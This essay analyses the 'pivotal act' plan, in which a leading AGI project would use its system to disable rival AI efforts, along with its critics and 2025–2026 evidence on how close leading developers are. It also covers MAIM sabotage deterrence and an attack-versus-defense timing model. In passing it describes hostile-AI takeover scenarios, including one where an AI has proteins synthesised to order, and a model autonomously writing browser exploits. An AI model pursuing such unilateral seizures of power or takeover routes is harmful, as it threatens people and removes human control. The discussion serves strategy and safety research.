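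Critch agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first project is safe and the world lets others continue, one of them will probably build something lethal. But he did not think it followed that the first project should attack the rest. He argued that a company will probably have other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. The outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself at the last minute.

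Most of his post concerns the harm that such an intention does long before anyone acts on it. The project has to hire people who will accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and these people find it hard to work with other institutions. As the team grows and people come and go, they begin to suspect one another of losing commitment to the plan. If they get a powerful technology, they feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, and may act rashly. Competitors hear of the plan from former staff and fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they hurry and take more risks.

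This is most damaging to the version of the plan that allows for a few actors with AGI. That version works only if the leader's rivals are willing to wait, and they will find it harder to wait if they believe the leader is preparing to destroy their computers. If Critch is right, the figures in the table above depend partly on the leader's intentions. If each of five rivals has a 95% chance of holding back, and fear lowers this to 80%, the chance that all five hold back falls from 77% to 33%.

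One reader doubted that the intention would make much difference, because AI developers already had ample reason to race. Another argued that well-meaning projects need not race, since each should be equally happy for any of the others to do the job. A third imagined a contract under which every developer promises to stop if the first to succeed asks it to, and the first promises to treat the others well. The leader would then have to stop only the few who refused to sign. OpenAI had made a one-sided promise of this sort in 2018. All of these replies assume that each project can recognize which others are careful and well-meaning, and Critch argued that planning an attack makes such trust harder to build.

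The most common answer was that Critch had too much faith in governments. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, compared AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. He argued that the world had not banned this research despite alarming demonstrations and ideas for regulation, and that AI would be even harder to regulate because its dangers are less obvious and there is far more money in it. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, and then they could discuss the much more difficult thing. On a second forum, a reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* denied that supporters of pivotal acts were committing a fallacy. The reader said they had less hope of persuading global institutions, and that "humanity should do X" was not a plan.

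Wentworth thought the approaches should be compared by how much each reduced the chance of extinction. He estimated that, even allowing for other people's reactions, a project acting alone was multiple orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than a group of governments. Critch answered that this was again judging the act without considering the intentions that have to come before it.

The chance of aligning an AGI also limits Wentworth's estimate, because a project can't perform the act without an aligned AGI, whereas governments could close down dangerous projects before AGI exists. Suppose the chance of anyone aligning an AGI in time is 5%, which is probably more than Yudkowsky would have allowed. Acting alone then has at most a 5% chance of working, and it could be a hundred times more promising than an agreement only if the agreement's chance were at most one in 2,000. Wentworth later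 wrote that he should lose some credit for his original comment. In the year after he made it, the world had moved slightly closer to a ban on AI research, though there still wasn't one.

Another reader of the second forum suggested that technical and political ability can partly replace each other. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler of the whole world would need no special technology. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and more of one if it has less of the other. Critch liked this framing. The tradeoff explains why the plan depended so heavily on a lead, since a project that expects no help from governments has to make up for that entirely with better technology.

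One reader questioned Critch's second premise, asking why a safe leader would have to shut anyone down. The reader suggested that it could instead supply vaccines against engineered diseases, threaten to disable any AI that attacked people, and help rivals reach agreements, while its advantages in research and business let it grow faster than they did. But the same reader noted that safety takes time and money, so less careful projects might overtake the leader. Defending the world this way therefore also requires a lead, and for longer than a single act would.

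### How quickly anyone could carry it out

An engineer who read Critch's post objected to pivotal acts on practical grounds. In the engineer's experience, thinking of a solution is less than 1% of the work of making it real, and a superintelligent AI would shorten only some of the rest. Machines that can melt GPUs don't exist. To make them, a project would have to order parts, build equipment, find out why it doesn't work, and order more parts. Parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive in normal times, and some took over a year during the chip shortage of the early 2020s.

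Three rounds of orders at the normal speed take about eight to ten months. Adding these to 12 months of alignment work would use almost all of a two-year window. The project would also be spending billions of dollars on an unusual factory while its technicians talked about their work in bars and its competitors tried to hire them.

Software alone might be quicker, but the act has to reach every dangerous project. The engineer compared such an act to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet had a single type of target that its makers knew exactly, it probably took two governments to produce, and it destroyed perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges.

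A reader replied that AI-designed nanotechnology would be more like living things than a factory. It could copy itself from cheap, common materials, so the project would have to make only the first machine. Yudkowsky describes something similar in *AGI Ruin* as a lower bound on what a hostile AI could do. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and gets someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The engineer was not convinced that the first machine would be quick to make. Even with a complete production line, Pfizer was aiming to cut the time for a batch of its COVID-19 vaccine from 15 weeks to eight.

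Neither side could show how long a pivotal act would take, because nobody knows how much an AI could do without new equipment. But if the engineer was even roughly right about *P*, a window of a few months would be too short for any act that requires new machines.

### Spreading the work over many institutions

Critch did not deny that humanity had to change course. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), he calls the safer situation a pivotal outcome and argues that many institutions could each bring about part of it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to destroy the electronics of any computers that seem to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices and various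 governments installed them on their own territory.

He thought a process would be safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because it doesn't alarm everyone or require staff willing to commit sabotage. He did not predict that it would succeed.

Yudkowsky asked in reply what "way more secure" meant, who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the plan included killing leaders who opposed it. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are frightening, and he thought Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. Another reader suspected that a pulse device without a nuclear warhead would still need explosives. The immune system would then amount to missiles that fire automatically when a detector reports a rogue AI, perhaps at another country and perhaps by mistake.

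These are good objections to the example, which Critch had admitted needed far more detail. They weaken his general argument less, because governments have other ways to limit AI development.

A process of this kind doesn't need a leading project, and it can start before anyone has AGI. It has to finish before the first careless builder arrives, so it may have years, while a leading project would have only the window after its own success. But companies would have to show outsiders what their systems can do, which would give up part of the secrecy that Yudkowsky had required in 2017. A demonstration impressive enough to move governments might also convince them to join the race.

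### A messy problem and a tidy one

Jan Kulveit, the researcher who compared AI safety with making a nuclear power plant safe, also objected to thinking in terms of pivotal acts. He called the concept a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. Reducing the risk from AI is complicated and ambiguous. Inventing nanobots that destroy GPUs is a more definite problem, but Kulveit thought it was harder. He challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

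He also thought that sharply separating pivotal acts from all other acts leads people to make other sharp divisions. They divide AI systems into strong ones that can perform pivotal acts and weak ones that can't, then divide safety tools into those that work on strong systems and those that don't, and overlook everything in between.

Bensinger answered that the tidy problem only looked harder than the messy one because someone had described a definite series of events, which made its difficulty easier to see. People who stay vague can feel more hopeful without having better reasons for hope. He also gave little weight to the lack of precedents, since AGI would itself be new. People who rely on a rule that dramatic interventions seldom help would get no warning of an exception.

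Kulveit expected most of the safety to come from sources other than dramatic acts, though he did not claim that such acts never work. He thought that developers would have growing commercial reasons to do some alignment work, because aligned systems are more useful. These pressures might become strong enough without any event that looked important when it happened, but he did not claim that they would. He agreed that it was worth asking at what point the danger is supposed to end under any given plan. Many modest proposals leave this unspecified, and the concept of a pivotal act helps expose the gap even if nobody should attempt one.

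### Christiano's objections

In June 2022, Christiano responded to *AGI Ruin* with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed with much of it, including that AI might well disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He also agreed that persuading the world not to build powerful AI would take a kind of cooperation that had often failed in easier cases, and the response to COVID-19 had made him less confident that humanity would meet the challenge.

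But he called the idea of a pivotal act "misguided". Aligned AI systems could shorten the period of risk by helping with alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and by using up what he called "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. No single contribution would have to be decisive. He also disagreed with Yudkowsky's answer to Ngo, because he expected AI to help greatly with alignment research by the time it could double the pace of AI research in general.

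This follows from the gradual takeoff that Christiano had been predicting since 2018. If many people have nearly equal systems, no project can perform a pivotal act, but many can contribute to safety. He wrote that by the time any AI could easily overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AIs would already have killed people in more boring ways or transformed human research.

Christiano also objected to the politics of the plan. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a company gains overwhelming power and uses it for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano argued that the same power would let the company dictate a new world order, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be to take over the world in secret, how strongly governments would react, and how toxic this kind of plan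 is. He thought winning the same restrictions through ordinary politics would be an unusual success, but he gave it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gave human survival by any route.

Christiano stated most of these points without arguing for them. They are most convincing on how governments would react, since even Yudkowsky's 2017 plan had left the project open to a determined state, and less convincing on whether weaker AI systems can do enough in time. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, a later essay, treats the two as representatives of opposing camps in AI safety. One argument in the discussion around it is that progress could be gradual and predictable until AGI and then jump to superintelligence. Plans that use AI to build defenses depend on developers being able to stop at a system that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more capable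 than people. If they can't, the useful period that Christiano expects may be very short.

The DeepMind researchers mostly sided with him. Point 6, the necessity of a pivotal act, was among the points they disagreed with most. They thought somebody had to end the acute risk period, but not that a small number of actors had to do it in one sudden step. One of them wrote that most of the world would be glad if nobody built such an ambitious and dangerous AGI, so a tiny group that built one would be threatening everyone else, which is nearly the opposite of saving the world.

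The person who ran the survey later explained that the alignment team could advise on projects but couldn't shut them down. No team could have complete control, because people who wanted to run a forbidden project could leave and start their own company. That would add a careless rival who already knew the leader's methods.

### A powerful system in a weak country

Wei Dai raised a more specific worry about governments. Yudkowsky had told him it was easiest to imagine Demis Hassabis setting up a closed team within DeepMind or making an emergency pact with Singapore. Wei Dai doubted that a small country could protect the project. He thought several major governments would be very tempted to seize the AGI and the people who ran it. Singapore would also be under enormous legal and diplomatic pressure if the project had just destroyed a lot of other people's valuable property.

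One answer was that Singapore would be a much less attractive target if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects. That may be true once the act has begun, but it doesn't protect the project during the year or more when, according to Yudkowsky, its system is dangerous but not yet aligned well enough to use. A large country could defend the project better but could also take control of it.

Yudkowsky conceded that, even if someone solved alignment, he did not see how a project could realistically get into a position to act in anything like the current world. Wei Dai had not realized that the plan had such a large political component and suggested that Yudkowsky mention it more often. He feared that researchers might solve alignment by some miracle and still fail because nobody had been working on the politics.

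### Still the advice in late 2022

None of this changed what people at MIRI told the leading developers. In late 2022, Bensinger still recommended that they aim for a pivotal act, and that they choose the one that was easiest to align among those that would end the acute risk period. He thought it was crucial for anyone trying to build AGI to have a plan for aligning and using it. MIRI itself had no organizational plan for solving alignment, and was funding any neglected idea with even "a tiny scrap of hope" while it looked for one that deserved its full effort.

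A reader saw a large difference between thinking that humanity needs a pivotal act and recommending one to the companies advancing AI fastest. The act would take extremely good judgment, and the reader thought those companies had shown bad judgment by being in that business at all. The recommendation conflicts with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, when he found no project that met his conditions, and nothing suggests that MIRI had since found one.

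Bensinger restated the case for a general audience in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). He expected humanity to destroy itself within five years of inventing AGI that can reason about the hard sciences as well as people do, and plausibly within three months or a year. He counted this AGI as invented once a developer correctly recognizes that it could build such a system within a year. If the danger arrived after one year, a project that took the whole year to build its system would therefore have no time left to align it.

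He still described a pivotal act as the obvious use for an AGI, if it made sense to build one at all. But he now mentioned it together with "some other way to pause" AI development, and wrote that the urgent priority was to stop development either before AGI existed or before it spread. MIRI soon put its effort into stopping it before AGI existed.

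## 2023–2026: how far apart the leading developers are

Yudkowsky's standard in 2017 was a project that was two years ahead of everyone else, had few rivals and kept its methods secret. On the public evidence, no developer is close to that. In late 2026 at least three companies had models within months of one another, and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, were a few months behind those. A larger lead could still exist, because public scores don't cover unreleased models.

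### A record that lasted about a week

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A score means little by itself, but people can use the scores to compare models released years apart.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that it scored 174, above the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

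On Epoch's trend, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points correspond to about four months of progress. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. If the whole frontier has sped up that much, five points now correspond to about two months. The two-month figure is rougher because METR's baseline and Epoch's trend cover different periods.

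OpenAI needed eight days at most to catch up, presumably because its next model was almost ready when Anthropic's came out. Converting points to months therefore exaggerates the distance between the companies, since it compares Anthropic's new model with OpenAI's previous one. The eight days don't measure the true lead either, because outsiders don't know when each company first had a working version.

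Epoch's data go back to 2023. The table shows how long some of the record scores stood before a different developer released a model that scored within one point of the record. At the recent rate of progress, a one-point gain takes less than a month.

| Record | First rival within a point | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI), September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 |
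| o3 (OpenAI), April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 84 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI), March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI), April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 8 at most |

OpenAI's lead in 2023 was close to the one-year lead that Yudkowsky rated as "improving". It may have been shorter, because Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130, and Anthropic had a model that scored 121 by August 2023. Since September 2024, no record score has gone unmatched for longer than 130 days.

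The leads have shrunk much less in points than in time. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, so OpenAI's one-year lead amounted to about 6 points. Fable 5.2 opened a gap of 5 points. The same gap closes sooner in a faster field, an effect Kokotajlo had overlooked in 2019.

### What the scores leave out

Epoch has published two different scores for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives it 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, while by October *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave them 169 and 166. The three-point difference between Astra's two scores is more than half the gap that Fable 5.2 opened in November. The ranking is more certain than the size of the gaps. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 99% chance that Astra is more capable than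 Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which also scores 169.

Who leads also depends on the kind of work. Lee found that Astra had set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and AI research, and found a similar pattern in the next generation. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A pivotal act would need a lead in the particular abilities it used, and one company may not lead in all of them.

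All these models also fall short of AGI. Hong gave six of them, including the two with the highest scores, real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. An earlier round of the same test found that models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Research depends heavily on those last two skills, and a company could be well ahead in them without its benchmark scores showing it.

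### How many developers are close behind

OpenAI and Anthropic also led the index published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. On September 9, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were tied for first (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In November, Fable 5.2 took first place with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

Google was close behind them. Its Gemini 4 Argon, released to the public on October 13, scored 166 on Epoch's index. That was three points below the record at the time, or about two and a half months behind at the recent trend. Mantell and Stewart described this as Google's closest approach to the frontier since February. About a month earlier, a new Google model had scored 157. In late November, Kan and colleagues called the later Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but still overrated.

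Several other developers are close behind these three companies. In Epoch's data from September 1, before GPT-6 Astra, eight developers had a public model within 7.3 points of the best. They were Anthropic (162.5), OpenAI (161.7), Moonshot (157.3), Google (157.1), Alibaba (156.4), xAI (156.2), and DeepSeek and Meta (both 155.2). At 14 points a year, 7.3 points is just over six months of progress. These developers are much closer together than the five rivals in the earlier example, which were spread at random over 24 months.

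Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the gap between open and closed models gives a fair idea of how far China is behind the United States.

| Measure | Date | How far open-weight models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier scores, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Frontier scores, Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |
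| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months |

The first two figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days between a proprietary model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model on that measure, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, about the same as the best closed models in March and April. By then, the leading models had reached 171. Some of these cybersecurity scores depend on only a few tests.

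The last figure, about 4.4 months, comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and Epoch's data support it. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, in July 2026, 133 days after the first closed model to score that high came out. But Mozilla also gives Epoch's average gap as 8 points, or about four months, although gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months at the recent rate. These estimates can easily be off by a few months, depending on how the models are matched.

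Mozilla found that open models were catching up with closed ones. The length of task that open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, so if both rates held, open models would match them in about eleven months. These rates are a weak basis for a forecast, since each new closed model widens the gap again.

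Benchmark scores may also overstate the open models' abilities. When Epoch tried these models on its own work, they struggled with even the well-defined tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, which had matched o1-mini's score in January 2025. They think this has changed, and that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs on which Anthropic built its revenue. They also warn against using a single set of benchmarks to measure the gap over several years, because every benchmark reflects what models could do when it was designed.

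The United States' lead over China is much larger in hardware than in models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. New capacity grows about 2.5-fold each year. If China's total grew at the same rate, it would reach the present American total in a little over two years. Yet Chinese models are only three to seven months behind, so either hardware matters less than its cost suggests or Chinese developers are getting much of their progress from other sources. American chips are also divided among several competing companies.

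### How capability spreads

Developers can learn from one another's publications, hire one another's staff, download open-weight models, steal one another's work, or train on a rival's outputs. Yudkowsky's closure condition was meant to prevent all of this.

The leading American companies, at least, probably reveal less in their publications than they did in 2017. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected to publish less over time. Developers of open-weight models still reveal a lot, and DeepSeek released R1 with a paper on how it had trained the model. Even these developers withhold some information. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data.

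Secrecy also doesn't stop people from changing jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. Only about a year and a half after Thinking Machines was founded, in July 2026, its Inkling-Small model scored 150 on Epoch's index, matching GPT-5's score from eleven months earlier. Experienced staff can't fully explain this, because the company could also use public research and other developers' open models.

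Publishing a model's weights gives its abilities to everyone at once, and the developer can't take them back. This matters for computer security because attackers can use a software fix to find the flaw it repairs, and users often receive the fix after a delay. In a test by Epoch, researchers gave GLM 5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser. Without human help, it built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, although it failed against Chrome. A malicious web page built this way could read files on a visitor's computer.

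Anthropic tries to control the same kind of ability by offering one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply to use Mythos. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't do this, because users can remove the safeguards.

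Theft is the hardest of these routes to measure, since neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to disclose it. In 2025, AI companies' security was generally thought to be far too weak to stop a determined government. Smugglers also get hardware past official barriers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

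Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can do this without breaking into a rival's systems, by sending huge numbers of questions to the rival's public product and training its own model on the answers. This weakens Wei Dai's idea of selling what an AI does while hiding how it works, because a competitor can acquire some of the ability without learning the method.

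American developers have accused DeepSeek of distilling their models. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build a competitor.

The measured gaps don't show how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A company that relied entirely on distillation would have to wait for a stronger model to come out, and would then normally remain somewhat behind it. One would expect a steady lag of a few months in that case, but also if Chinese developers were doing their own research and reaching the same results slightly later. A better test would be whether the lag changed if American companies prevented distillation or stopped releasing their best models.

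### Whether one company could be pulling away

Companies use new models before they release them. Anthropic's engineers worked with Fable 5.2 during prerelease testing, and Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon about two weeks before everyone else. A company could therefore be further ahead than public rankings show. But its rivals probably have unreleased models too, so its lead would be larger than it appears only if its unreleased progress exceeded theirs.

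A lead could also grow if one company's AI made its research much faster than anyone else's, which is why METR's assessment of Anthropic is important. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on released and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

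Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to AI's help with the research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Lorica also notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

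In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought the findings meant that Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is crossed when AI doubles the fastest earlier pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her simplest extrapolation, which assumes that each speed-up helps to produce the next, has superintelligence arriving within a year.

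Outsiders would have trouble noticing a company that was pulling away like this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that Anthropic's models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic removed from the main assessment most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could "accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its competitors don't, which is some evidence that developers are keeping research from one another. But it can't be sure what OpenAI or Google has discovered independently.

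If two developers start level and one doubles its pace, that developer would still need a long time to build the lead Yudkowsky wanted.

| Rival's pace | How far behind the rival is after a year | Time until the rival is two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months | 2 years |
| 1.4 times the old pace | 5 months | 4 years and 8 months |
| Twice the old pace | Level | Never |

The middle row uses METR's estimate for all developers, including Anthropic, so the typical rival may be slower than the row shows. METR suggested two other explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or other developers might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, part of its apparent acceleration is not real, and its lead would grow more slowly than the table implies.

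OpenAI, at least, does not seem to be in the top row. Its best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 points in the thirteen months to October 2025, from o1-mini's 136.6 to GPT-5 Pro's 150.3, and by about 19 more in the next eleven months, to GPT-6 Astra's 169. The second rise was about 1.6 times as fast as the first, or 1.3 times using Lee's score of 166 for Astra. The comparison is rough because it covers so few models, and it doesn't show how much of the change is due to AI's help with research. But it suggests that Anthropic is not the only developer whose progress has sped up.

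So faster progress has probably not stayed with one company, and the near-tie between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fits this. Only a lasting difference in pace would separate the two companies. Their lead over everyone else could grow if they kept their best models internal, since nobody can distill a model without access to its outputs. Google would have to keep up without access to those models, which it may well be able to do, and developers in China would lose whatever part of their progress comes from American models. The two companies would also give up the income from selling their best models, which was Christiano's reason for doubting that a secretive project could stay ahead.

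## Which steps fail when several developers are level

In late 2026, the leading developer's closest rivals seem to be weeks or months behind it. These rivals affect each step of the pivotal-act plan differently.

| Step | What near-equal rivals do to it |
|---|---|
| Pausing to align the system | Break it, unless they pause too |
| Keeping methods secret | Weaken it, because there is no longer much of a lead to protect |
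| Acting first | Weaken it, because they may notice and interfere |
| Overpowering rivals | Break it, unless attack is much easier than defense |
| Holding a veto afterward | Break it for one project, though a group might share one |
| Being accepted by others | Leave it possible, and make it much harder to do without |

### Pausing and keeping secrets

In the earlier example, the leader spent 12 months aligning its system and 3 more on the act. A rival two months behind would have its own dangerous system in month 2, more than a year before the leader finished. If the leader pauses and the rival doesn't, the rival takes the lead.

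*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a game in which two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. The leading state may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the trailing state has a reason to cut corners. If they are level, neither has that strength, and a state that pauses alone falls behind. But the paper also looks for conditions under which pausing is in both states' interest, and a joint pause doesn't require either state to be ahead.

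RAND, an American policy research organization, has modeled the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks. On that view, belief in pivotal acts makes a pause harder to agree on, because developers who think the first to get AGI can stop all the others see more value in being first.

In the 2017 plan, secrecy protected the lead and kept dangerous code away from people who would run it without restraints. Once rivals have similar systems, there is little lead left to protect. Keeping dangerous code away from such people matters as much as ever, but no developer can do it alone, because thieves can pick the developer with the worst security, and a single developer that publishes its model's weights undoes everyone else's precautions.

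### Acting first when rivals can interfere

Even when several developers are level, one of them will be able to attempt a pivotal act first, if only by a few weeks. But the others may see the attempt coming. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate the world with AI. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

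States would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AIs do AI research without human involvement. To make the standoff more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other what they would attack, build data centers away from cities and accept inspections.

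The threat of sabotage gives a project another deadline, which depends on how visible the project is. Suppose a project has a 24-month lead and would finish its act in month 15. It still fails if a foreign government notices it in month 6 and disables its data centers in month 9. The government doesn't need comparable AI to do this. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a country with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

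Several critics doubt that these threats would keep the peace. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a country that approaches superintelligence in small steps never crosses an obvious line. They also doubt that a government would carry out its threat. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination than to sabotage an American project and risk nuclear war.

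David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), found the proposal circular. States are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. He also thought sabotage would only delay a determined rival. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued at a slower pace.

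Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines what spies can learn about a rival's AI project. Chips and data centers are fairly easy to count, but a better algorithm is harder to detect, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. A government might therefore miss a real bid for dominance, or attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for ordinary cloud computing. If each side fears that the other will strike by mistake, both have a reason to strike first.

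Others question whether the threat would deter anyone, and if so, for how long. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a country loses about as much by giving up its program as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the threat works only on leaders who already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably make the arrangement temporary.

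MAIM also conflicts with the secrecy that the pivotal-act plan requires. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI from spreading to non-state groups, yet weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They also argue that vague threats can work. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States hasn't said exactly how it would respond to one. Even a country that ignored the threat would have to spend money protecting its data centers, which would slow it down.

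They are probably right that the danger exists anyway, but this doesn't show that MAIM would contain it for long. How long MAIM would contain it hardly matters for a pivotal act, because sabotage can spoil a project's plan without stopping the project. If the leader is two months ahead, an attack that delays it by three months leaves it a month behind. The delays Abecassis saw in his exercises count against MAIM as a way to prevent superintelligence, but also against any project that hopes to act first.

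Poor visibility might sometimes help a project. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might be good enough at finding weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defenses to allow a "splendid first cyber strike". Rivals might get little warning of an act carried out this way. But the project might be watched without knowing it, and its rivals could not rule out that it was preparing to strike. Mitre also warned that a race for superiority could trigger a conflict rather than deter one.

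A longer lead may make a project more likely to be sabotaged. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM argued that states feel threatened by the gap between their AI and a rival's, so they have less reason to attack while the gap is small. By this argument, a project with the lead that the plan requires, two years by Yudkowsky's standard, would give foreign governments a very strong reason to attack it unless it could hide that lead. Level developers have less to fear from each other until one of them starts something that could quickly open a gap, such as a recursion.

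### Overpowering a rival with similar AI

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, model a conflict between an AGI and another that arrives later. Both are trying to gain power for themselves, but the model also fits a project that uses its AGI against another project's. The first one wins if it can attack before the second has built a defense:

attack time < lag + defense time.

If takeoff takes equally long for both sides, its length doesn't matter, because it delays the attack and the defense by the same amount. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defense takes 20. The attacker then needs the defender to lag by more than 10 days. In the table, each of the three times has an assumed standard deviation of 3 days.

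| Average lag | Chance that the attack comes first |
|---|---|
| 60 days | Almost 100% |
| 15 days | 83% |
| 10 days | 50% |
| 5 days | 17% |

With these numbers, a reckless project with a two-month lead would win easily. A careful one probably wouldn't, because it can't begin its attack until it has aligned its system. If that takes 12 months, a rival that started two months behind will have had ten months to prepare a defense. The careful leader can still win if defense is practically impossible, but then a reckless rival could have attacked it first.

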